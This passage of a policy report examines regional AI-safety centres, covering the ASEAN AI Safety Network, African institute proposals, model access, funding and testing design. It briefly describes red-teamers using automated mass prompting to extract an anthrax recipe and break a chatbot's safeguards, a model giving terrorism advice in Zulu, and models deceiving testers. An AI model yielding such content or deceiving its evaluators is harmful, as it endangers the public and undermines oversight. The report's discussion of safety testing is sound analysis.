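# Regional AI-safety centres for shared testing, incident investigation and advice

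## What a regional AI-safety centre is and why countries would share one

A regional AI-safety centre is a body that several neighbouring countries share to test AI models, investigate AI incidents and advise their governments without each building a full institute. As of December 2026, the idea has mostly not been put into practice. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has founded a network by declaration, the European Union has an AI Office with legal powers over companies, and the rest are proposals, most of them African. Neighbouring countries have long shared similar bodies to assess medicines, inspect nuclear sites, investigate air accidents and track disease.

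Through a regional centre, countries would share some or all of the work of an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Some of these bodies have other names, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute.

### The first institutes

Britain created the first national AI safety institute. The government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI in general, and no power to regulate.

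Other institutes followed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, lists similar ones in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Since 2024, an international network has linked some of the national bodies.

The two oldest institutes, the British and the American, have become less alike. The British institute tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before and after their release, gives away much of its testing software, funds outside research and briefs ministers. The American one has changed its name twice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

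### Three jobs and what each one needs

Testing means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The reporter who visited the British institute in May 2026 watched four specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star. Other evaluations measure ability. For example, the institute has had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

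Testing a model takes machine-learning engineers and people who know enough about pathogens or network intrusion to judge whether an answer is dangerous. It also takes computing power, both to send prompts in bulk and to run any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Testers need few legal powers, but they do need the developer's agreement and staff whom both the developer and the government trust with secrets.

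The bigger question is how much access to a model its developer gives outside testers. The developer might let them use the public product, an unreleased model, internal records or the model's weights. *AI Safety Institutes*, a guest essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes "black-box" access, where testers see only inputs and outputs, from "white-box" access to the model's internals. It argues that a thorough evaluation may need more than the query access companies usually offer.

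Investigating incidents is different work from testing. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks out of its intended limits, as in the July 2026 case that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A shared centre is probably best suited to safety investigations, which seek causes and lessons and stay separate from any inquiry into blame or punishment. Investigators need access to the logs, the exact version of the model and the engineers who ran it to reconstruct what happened. Computing costs are modest because rerunning one model under known conditions is a smaller task than testing a dozen.

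Investigating incidents requires legal powers that are hard to establish. Someone must have a duty to report the incident, and investigators need a right to see records that a company, possibly a foreign one worried about lawsuits, would rather keep private. Even Britain has not settled these rules. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said only that they would examine how operators could identify and report serious incidents and near misses, possibly through a cyber security bill. Work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, was "underway".

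Advising governments needs the least equipment. It takes a few people who can explain test results to a minister, access to those results, and a recognised channel to the people who decide. Britain has made that channel very direct. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announces a second post for Leung as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

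But closeness to a government can also threaten a centre's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics in the ABC News report feared that findings could be altered or muted in deference to industry. A centre owned by several governments would be harder for any one of them to silence, although each could also ignore it more easily.

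### What a country would have to match

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff, separate policy and operations teams, and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute.

The American centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of the British budget. The centre had around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, who also list C$50 million for Canada's institute and $37 million to set up Singapore's.

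So a government can open an institute for far less than Britain spends. But a small institute in Nairobi or Lima would not be in the home jurisdiction of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as one in Washington is. The American centre's position is not secure either. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

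Salaries are a smaller part of the British AI Security Institute's annual budget than one might expect. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. A hundred people at the top of that range would cost £14.5 million before pensions, less than a quarter of the budget. Many regions could raise that much, but they might struggle to find the hundred people.

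### Four reasons to pool

The plainest reason is fixed cost. A test suite costs about the same to build whether one government reads the results or ten do, and much of the cost falls before anyone tests anything. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a standard English-language test for social bias that evaluators adapted for India. They had to:

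- go through the question templates by hand, removing, changing and adding some;
- pay annotators to check that the templates made sense in India;
- translate them into seven Indian languages, and have human translators check the machine's work;
- devise new ways of scoring.

Hardware adds to the cost. Dias cites an estimate that 75 percent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, are in the United States, and that only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. If ten countries evenly split a budget the size of Britain's, each would pay £6.6 million a year, though nobody has shown that a shared centre would need that much.

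Specialists are scarcer than money. The British institute has hired people who turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a "tour of duty", and it opened an office in San Francisco to be near more of them. Few governments can count on attracting such people. If a region has fifteen people who can do this work, they will get more done together than split into groups of three across five capitals, because a single evaluation may need a biologist, a security researcher and several engineers at once. Secrecy makes a shared centre harder to staff. The British institute's job advert requires a national security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years. A regional centre has no single state to vet its staff, so its members would have to agree to trust one another's checks.

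Sharing a centre could also give countries more bargaining power. A small country has little to offer a developer in return for early access to a model, but a bloc could negotiate on behalf of a large market. I expect politicians to like this argument best, but the evidence for it is weak.

India accounts for 16 percent of visits to ChatGPT, according to Dias, second only to the United States, and it has its own AI-safety institute. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic chose only one government body outside the United States, the British institute, to test its Mythos model. One case proves little, and the usage figures are for OpenAI's product rather than Anthropic's, but technical reputation and security ties seem to have counted for more than the number of users. A bloc might earn both in time, but not simply by combining its members' populations.

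Shared languages are the strongest reason for countries to share a centre. Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages and Southeast Asia about 1,200, while less than a fifth of the world's people speak English, which developers and testers mostly work in. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Hausa, and testing in English won't reveal this. Languages like Hausa, Swahili and Malay cross borders, so one good test serves several countries, and testers need only the public version of a model to run it. Some tests will still have to be national, because Dias warns against treating developing countries as all alike. For instance, the standard bias test leaves out caste, which matters a great deal in India and much less in most other places.

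### Who gets access to the models

A region could set up, staff and fund a centre and still have no more access to models than any paying customer, because developers mostly share unreleased models voluntarily, and with very few governments. The clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public for fear of its hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on the model six days after the announcement. Even the institute's access had limits. The Star reported that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained, though the institute itself claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the truth may differ from company to company.

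Legal powers are one way around this problem. The EU's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions, and the essay on the OECD's site describes the office's access to models as legally guaranteed. No other regional body has comparable powers.

The United States government has opted for voluntary promises from companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical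 controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company should also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. More importantly for a regional centre, the companies will pick and hire the auditors themselves, and none of the dated commitments gives any government, American or foreign, a model to test or an audit report to read. The auditors could become a useful second-hand source if the companies agreed to share the findings, but so far the companies have not promised to do so.

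A centre could still test models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A centre with its own computing power could therefore study, without anyone's permission, roughly what frontier models could do half a year before, at least in hacking. It could not warn its members ahead of a release, but it could tell them what is already in circulation. The doubt about access is a serious objection to a centre meant to test frontier models before release, but a much weaker one to a centre that tests in local languages and on open models.

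### Four designs

How much access and legal power a centre needs also depends on how much its members hand over to it. There are four basic designs:

- *Coordinating network*: national bodies do the work and a small secretariat connects them.
- *Hub*: one institute with its own technical staff serves countries that keep all the decisions.
- *Joint agency*: a treaty body carries out a task, such as inspection or investigation, on behalf of its members.
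- *Regional authority*: the shared body can compel companies to act.

A network is quick to set up, but it can only connect capacity that its members already have. A hub creates new capacity and needs no new law beyond a host agreement and a budget. A joint agency requires delegation, which is a country's formal transfer of a task to another body. A regional authority requires members to give up some of their power over companies, which governments rarely do outside a much larger political union.

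### The September 2026 call

Heads of government now support the demand that every region should have some such capacity. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Most of the countries are European, and none are Latin American. The rest are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

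The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Most relevant to regional centres, they ask governments and "regional organisations" to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".

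*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The absent countries include the home of all six companies in the White House accord and the one whose government has the best-funded institute. The signatories did not name a body to do the evaluations or set a budget or deadline. They also did not say who decides which evaluators are qualified, or what happens when a developer refuses them access.

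## The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asia has gone further towards a shared AI-safety body than any region except Europe. At a summit in October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe), with a coordinating role and a planned secretariat in Malaysia. ASEAN's eleven members include Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, and Timor-Leste, which joined at the same summit.

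### From proposal to declaration

The network began as a Malaysian project. In January 2025, the year Malaysia chaired ASEAN, the region's digital ministers endorsed the idea at a meeting in Bangkok. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a statement from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that hosts the centre responsible for the work. The statement does not include the study's findings or any alternative designs that Malaysia considered.

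ASEAN already had guidance on AI, but no dedicated safety body to help members follow it. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, delivered in August 2025, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2025), listed a 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics, an expanded version of it, and a Responsible AI Roadmap. Kao said that ministers had approved the last two in January 2025. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, says instead that the roadmap came out in March 2025 and that ASEAN had not yet endorsed it. The disagreement matters because Kao has since presented the network as a step towards carrying out the roadmap.

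In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the network's initial rollout was expected by early 2026. ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The expected start then moved back, and by December the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave only 2026, without a month or quarter.

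Digital ministers met again in Hanoi in January 2026 and endorsed the declaration their leaders had already adopted. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced afterwards that the secretariat would be based in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network had still not been formally launched by 18 July, when Kao said in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

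It is unclear whether ASEAN had kept that promise by early December 2026. The November summits in Manila were an obvious occasion for a launch. Two reports of the ASEAN–Japan meeting there describe new cooperation on AI but don't mention the network opening: 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). This is only weak evidence that it hadn't opened, since both reports were about Japan. ASEAN certainly has a declaration and a host city, but a working secretariat is unconfirmed.

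### What the leaders agreed to

The network is voluntary and non-binding, so neither governments nor AI developers have any obligations to it. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary of the declaration for civil-society groups, the network is to respect national sovereignty while encouraging members to align with regional principles and international standards.

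ASEAN members were willing to bind themselves on digital trade, but for AI safety they chose an instrument that commits them to very little. In the Shanghai speech, Kao described the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a digital trade pact that members were due to sign in November 2026, as legally binding and region-wide. The agreement also covers cooperation on AI.

CADE lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines, supporting the development of national and regional safeguards, guiding policy and promoting good practice. A small office with capable staff, a travel budget and a mailing list could do all of this without having its own model to examine.

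The network sits low in ASEAN's hierarchy. Digital ministers meet once a year. A meeting of senior digital officials assists them and oversees a Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore leads. The network is meant to support the officials and the working group. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers chose the working group to lead "collective safety efforts" and named the network as one of the mechanisms to support it. A warning from the secretariat would probably have to go through the working group and the senior officials to reach a minister, which is a slow route if the warning concerns a model already in use.

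Funding is the least settled part of the network. The leaders left digital ministers to work out an operating framework and a "sustainable funding model", and asked Malaysia to bring back a formal proposal. When Gobind announced the secretariat's location in January 2026, the statement carried by The Star included no budget or staff numbers. The ministers' declaration from Hanoi has no funding commitment for the network, though it encourages outside countries and international organisations to help finance ASEAN's digital plans in general. Unless members agree on fixed contributions, Malaysia and foreign donors will probably pay for most of it.

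The plans give outsiders a large role. MyDIGITAL expects partnerships on training, research and knowledge exchange with companies, universities, international organisations and ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside powers with which it has formal relations, such as Japan and China. The declaration, as CADE quotes it, also names civil society as a partner.

Industry was involved from the first week. The opening photograph in GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* shows Malaysian officials at a Kuala Lumpur summit with a Microsoft vice president and staff of the World Economic Forum, whose Malaysian centre had led the feasibility study. The network has no budget, so it needs outside support of this kind, and companies may well be generous with training. But the functions listed in CADE's summary include no arrangement for developers to hand over models,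 test results or incident records, and a secretariat that relied on companies for its courses would find it hard to press them for any.

### One job out of three

The network covers advice, one of the three jobs a regional centre could do. It can collect expertise from the members and help officials turn it into guidance, but it has no mandate to test models or investigate incidents.

ASEAN's work on AI testing takes place outside the network. In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), adopted in Hanoi in January, ministers agreed to deepen work on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods with the Working Group on AI Governance, through the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. The statement covers the network separately and says that its partnership programme "focuses on capacity building". Within ASEAN, then, Singapore's working group handles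 the technical work, while training falls to Malaysia's secretariat.

This split may be reasonable, since officials who have never seen an evaluation can't make much use of its results, and a training programme could teach them to read one. But a member without its own testers gets no tests from the network, only help in learning how others do them.

There is no comparable arrangement for incidents. The closest is ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which helps members deal with cyberattacks. In the Hanoi declaration, the ministers wanted this team to support fast information-sharing across borders and joint responses to incidents. If an AI agent broke into computers in three member countries, the team would presumably be among the first to hear. But emergency responders try to stop an attack and restore the systems, not find out why a model behaved as it did, and the ministers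 did not link the team to the AI network.

Singapore has shown more interest in the subject than ASEAN has. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reported that a Singaporean minister of state, Tan Kiat How, said countries could agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication despite their different approaches to regulation. Singapore also has a national incident-reporting pilot. The network could adopt a common reporting form without new legal powers, since governments would only have to share what they already knew. That would be a modest start, and it would depend on companies reporting incidents to at least one government.

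### Why a network and not an institute

ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, argued for a network soon after the Bangkok meeting. It said that many ASEAN members lack the research facilities, specialists and rules to handle problems such as auditing a company's proprietary algorithm. Members also differ in how much AI they use, and a government with little experience of the technology may not recognise the harm it does. Because each national institute would reflect its own country's priorities and resources, ISIS Malaysia argued, a regional network "could be a more practical solution than standalone institutes".

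Chua and colleagues reached a similar view from six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025. They found that governments across the region agree AI is important but see it differently, and that all of them struggle with poor data, weak cybersecurity and a shortage of capacity. They call the region's diversity a "double-edged sword" for cooperation, and advise ASEAN to harmonise members' approaches rather than impose uniform rules. Because officials from Singapore, Brunei and Cambodia contributed to the report, it is a good guide to thinking inside these governments but a less independent check on whether that thinking is right.

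Unequal capacity is a good reason not to build eleven separate institutes, but a much weaker reason to prefer a network to a single shared institute. If one country has a strong testing team and several have none, a network would leave those countries waiting for that team's help, and a shared institute would help them more. ISIS Malaysia compared the network with standalone institutes but did not examine a shared one.

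ASEAN's way of making decisions probably explains more about why it chose a network over a joint institute. Its charter commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. It also makes consultation and consensus the basic rule, so one unwilling government can hold up a decision. All the members would have to agree on a joint institute's site, budget, director and hiring rules, while a network can start with only the members that want to take part.

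Non-interference makes the institute's work awkward too. Suppose a regional team tested a chatbot that one member's government had paid for, and found that it readily gave dangerous instructions in the national language. Publishing the result would amount to criticising that government. An investigation would interfere even more, because the team would be asking a ministry or a local company for records. Members could solve this by letting each country request tests of its own systems and decide whether to publish the results, but nobody seems to have proposed it.

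The declaration also covers less than the network's supporters wanted. ISIS Malaysia suggested that the network build tools to detect bias and frameworks to make algorithms more transparent. It wanted the work to start with an agreed scope and definitions, move on to training and pilot projects, and end with a lasting network that included groups outside government. Chua and colleagues recommended that ASEAN members cooperate on managing catastrophic risks. The leaders' text, as CADE summarises it, refers to coordinating research and lists misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms among the risks.

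### Help from Japan and China

Japan added a second channel for AI safety in the region on 17 November 2026, when it launched a partnership with ASEAN at the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila. EconoTimes, citing Japan's foreign ministry, calls it the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. According to 日本時事新聞's report on the Japanese Prime Minister's Office summary of the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that AI's rapid development was creating new weaknesses, and that Japan would work with ASEAN under the partnership to look for solutions to the most pressing problems.

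Neither account mentions a budget, a staff or a list of projects. The partnership's Japanese name uses the word for national security, and Takaichi's talk of new weaknesses suggests more concern with attacks on computer systems than with problems such as biased chatbots. The partnership's relationship to the network is also unclear. It could pay for the secretariat's work, or bypass the secretariat and deal with governments one by one.

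Japan was already an active partner, and proposed an AI "co-creation" initiative with the region on the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative covers joint projects on social problems, help with national strategies and laws, and training that includes AI security. The digital ministers' January statement then added testing. Japan could also lend the region evaluators from its own AI safety institute, which would help the smaller members far more than another strategy document, but the accounts of the new partnership contain no such offer.

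China is also courting the region, and ASEAN has been receptive. In Shanghai, Kao praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and spoke of closer coordination on standards, training and "safety norms". The day before the Japanese announcement, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia, also in Manila, had called for work with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards.

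Working with both sides fits Chua and colleagues' advice to handle great-power rivalry pragmatically, and it may bring money and training from each. This carries little risk for a body that only shares good practice. But if the network wanted to examine unreleased American models, the developers and the US government would ask who else could see the results. That is one more reason for a Southeast Asian testing programme to start with models that anyone can use or download, many of which are Chinese.

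### Could it do more than hold meetings?

The network has no testers and no powers, so it may produce little beyond workshops and communiqués, and the record so far supports this concern. Twenty-two months passed between the ministers' endorsement and the Manila summits, and the main visible results are a declaration, a second endorsement and the choice of a city.

ISIS Malaysia cites the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights as a partly successful model of bringing governments and civil society together. But the commission is a consultative body that works by consensus and has no power to investigate complaints. An AI network designed the same way could discuss incidents for years without establishing their causes.

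Supporters can reply that a secretariat's role can grow. ASEAN's disaster-relief centre in Jakarta, which Japan supports, shows that ASEAN can run a shared body that does practical work. It monitors hazards and helps send supplies and response teams to member countries. But the centre rests on a binding treaty, and governments generally want help after a typhoon. They are less likely to welcome outsiders investigating why a public-sector chatbot failed. The centre is therefore a better precedent for testing, which a government can treat as a service, than for investigation.

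Malaysia, the host, may also not be ready. Early in 2025, ISIS Malaysia warned that the country's National AI Office was new, that its role in steering regional work was unclear, and that it had to strengthen its own expertise before it could lead credibly. The office has had time to develop since then, but a secretariat made up mainly of coordinators would still need a source of technical knowledge.

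Singapore is the most likely source. It has a national institute, leads the working group and has run multilingual tests with other countries' institutes. It has also shown that it will build something expensive and share it with its neighbours, as it did with SEA-LION, an open model trained on Southeast Asian languages. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that users have downloaded SEA-LION more than 200,000 times and that companies across the region build on it.

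Relying on Singapore for testing has limits. Its testers work for the Singaporean government, whose ministers will decide what they test first. ISIS Malaysia describes the Singaporean institute as business-friendly and focused on innovation and practical use, so it may not test for what a neighbour most wants to know. Other governments may also hesitate to let Singaporean officials probe systems that their own ministries use. Because Singapore already leads the working group, it can offer tests to the region without involving Kuala Lumpur.

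The secretariat could supply the native speakers Singapore lacks. A test in Khmer or Lao needs them to write the prompts, check translations and judge whether an answer is dangerous or only badly phrased. A handful of staff in Kuala Lumpur could recruit these speakers through the member governments, keep a shared library of test questions and send the results to officials in plain language. Singapore's engineers would run the tests on public models. This could be done without a treaty or privileged access, but it would need an agreed budget and a commitment from Singapore to do the work, and neither has appeared.

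Singapore will have its best opportunity to offer one in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, set out the plans in June 2026. Baharudin reports that the main priority is to get more small businesses, workers and governments to use AI. Singapore will also invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, make it easier for data to cross borders, and try to align members' approaches to governing AI. Teo argued that most countries can't realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and should concentrate on being able to govern it and choose their own partners.

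That reasoning would support a shared testing service, and a governance toolkit could include testing software. But the plans Teo listed don't include a larger role for the safety network or any regional work on incidents. Singapore has made more ambitious proposals to a wider audience. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Teo's speech came a month before the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the agenda for 2027 may still change.

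## Proposals for an African AI safety institute

African governments have not founded a shared AI-safety body, even by declaration, as ASEAN's leaders did. Researchers have published several proposals for one, which go further than ASEAN's network by including testing. The three main proposals differ on who should host the body and leave most funding questions open.

The African Union (AU)'s Continental AI Strategy, adopted in 2024, offers some political backing for an African AI safety institute but does not create one. The strategy calls for technical standards on safety, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security.

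### Three proposals

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, proposes a single institute for the continent. The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region and develop policies to manage them. It would also set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as disinformation, and help governments and regulators build their own capacity. It would serve as a hub, and regulators would keep all their powers.

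The institute would also seek "access to advanced compute" to run automated evaluations of frontier models. According to Segun and colleagues, Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and 2 percent of its data centres. They don't say how much computing power the institute would need or who would supply it. The shortage may matter less than they suggest, because closed models run on the developer's hardware when testers send them prompts. Testers would need local computing mainly for open-weight models.

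The white paper does not name a host or specify a budget. It notes that some existing institutes are inside government and others outside it, but does not recommend either arrangement. It suggests companies and non-profits as sources of funding and investment.

The plan also proposes an early-warning system and an annual African Union forum, both separate from the institute. The early-warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, using benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. The forum would publish a report tracking AI incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. The plan does not make any body responsible for finding out why an incident happened.

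*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings brief (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), proposes that the Africa AI Council lead regional work on AI safety. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. Under the proposal, the Council would first convene a temporary working group of African experts, who would agree a regional position on AI risks and could represent the Council abroad. It would then create a permanent task force to check that models in use meet safety standards and to give governments research on which to base regulation.

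The task force would also help countries develop national units. As those units matured, it would change from a hub into a network through which they coordinate and share what they know.

The Council would still have to choose a host for the task force. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing groups such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. They list speed, autonomy, closeness to policymakers and recruitment as other matters to settle, but not money or computing power. Reporting to the Council may also be awkward for a task force that finds a popular product unsafe, because the Council's main purpose is to help African economies grow through AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation.

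*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) proposes a regional institute operating through the African Union (AU). The institute would pool scarce experts and build on the Continental AI Strategy and the AU's data policy framework. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, wants African institutions to test imported AI systems in local languages and conditions. Civil-society groups would play a central role because they often encounter harms long before they appear in official reports.

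Orembo gives the institute itself only a few sentences. They don't cover its budget, its computing needs, which part of the AU would run it, or what a national regulator would be required to do with its findings.

| | Segun and colleagues | Wiaterek and colleagues | Orembo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Test African models, evaluate frontier models, research, policy | Check models in use, research for governments, support national units | Test imported systems in African languages and settings |
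| Host | Not named | Working group at the Africa AI Council; task force host undecided | African Union, no organ named |
| Funding | Companies and non-profits; no budget | Not among the matters listed for decision | Not discussed |
| Computing | "Advanced compute", amount and supplier not given | Not among the matters listed for decision | Not discussed |
| National regulators | Receive help and advice | Receive research; national units gradually take over evaluations | Relationship not defined |

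The proposals are less independent than they look, because Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the white paper, as did Scott Timcke, a colleague of Orembo's. At a webinar in September 2025, Timcke called for a "transnationally oriented" African institute, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. A small group of specialists agrees that Africa needs a shared body, but their agreement is weak evidence that governments would pay for one.

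### The evidence of need

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which 160 researchers gathered evidence in 138 countries, according to *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), one of the index's funders. The researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by groups outside government. A country counted if it had evidence of at least one of these, and 11 of the 41 African countries did. Only Kenya had all three.

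This was a low standard, since part of the evidence for Kenya is a passage in a digital masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy. But data collection ended in November 2023, so the figure excludes anything African governments have done since.

The second edition, published in July 2026, covers November 2023 to September 2025. It uses a revised framework, so its scores are not a direct update of the 26.8 percent figure. African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) reports that African countries averaged 22 out of 100, against 35 worldwide, and that only 21 percent of the policy measures found in 39 African countries were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria recently adopted new measures on AI safety.

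The index is better evidence of weak AI governance than of a need for a shared testing centre. It records what governments and civic groups have written and done, not how often AI systems harm people, and a low score could equally justify spending on national regulators. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, also led the white paper and helps run a safety hub in Cape Town, so it has an interest in whether a shared centre is seen as necessary.

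Examples of AI failing in African languages make a more direct case for testing. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's preliminary report from July 2026, which describes machine translations that replaced antibiotics with insecticides and confused categories of disease. These examples show that dangerous errors happen, but Orembo does not name the languages or systems or give an error rate, so readers cannot tell how common such errors are.

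Newer models still perform worse in some languages and dialects than in others. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. Many African languages have far less text for models to learn from than Slovenian does, so their speakers may well fare worse.

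### What a model can do and where people use it

Orembo mainly argues that existing AI safety institutes overlook much of what goes wrong with AI in Africa. These institutes concentrate on *model risks*, which come from a model's capabilities, such as deceiving its testers, helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. *Deployment risks* arise when an institution uses a system among particular people. Orembo's examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal.

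The same model can therefore be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Orembo points out that many safeguards assume working courts, a data-protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. A company's transparency report, for example, does little good where nobody has the power to act on it.

The distinction is useful, but some risks fit both categories. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote in Zulu. Help with terrorism is a model risk by Orembo's definition, but here it depended on the user's language. A regional centre with good language skills could find both kinds of failure.

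The two kinds of risk also require different access. To study deployment, a centre needs permission to watch people use the product in a clinic, bank or ministry, but it rarely needs the developer's agreement. African governments control many of those places, so they could grant this permission themselves.

### Testing a medical translation tool

None of the three proposals sets out a test step by step. Suppose clinics in Malawi want to use an app to translate between English-speaking doctors and patients who speak Chichewa, a language also common in parts of Zambia and Mozambique. A regional centre could test it as follows.

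1. *Define the use.* The centre would ask the clinics who uses the app, for what, and whether anyone in the room can check it. Translating a patient's symptoms for a doctor carries different dangers from translating a doctor's instructions about a dose.
2. *Collect phrases.* Midwives, nurses and patients would supply perhaps 300 phrases typical of real consultations, including idioms, drug names, numbers and negatives such as "do not take this with food". The centre would keep some of them secret so that a developer couldn't train the app to pass.
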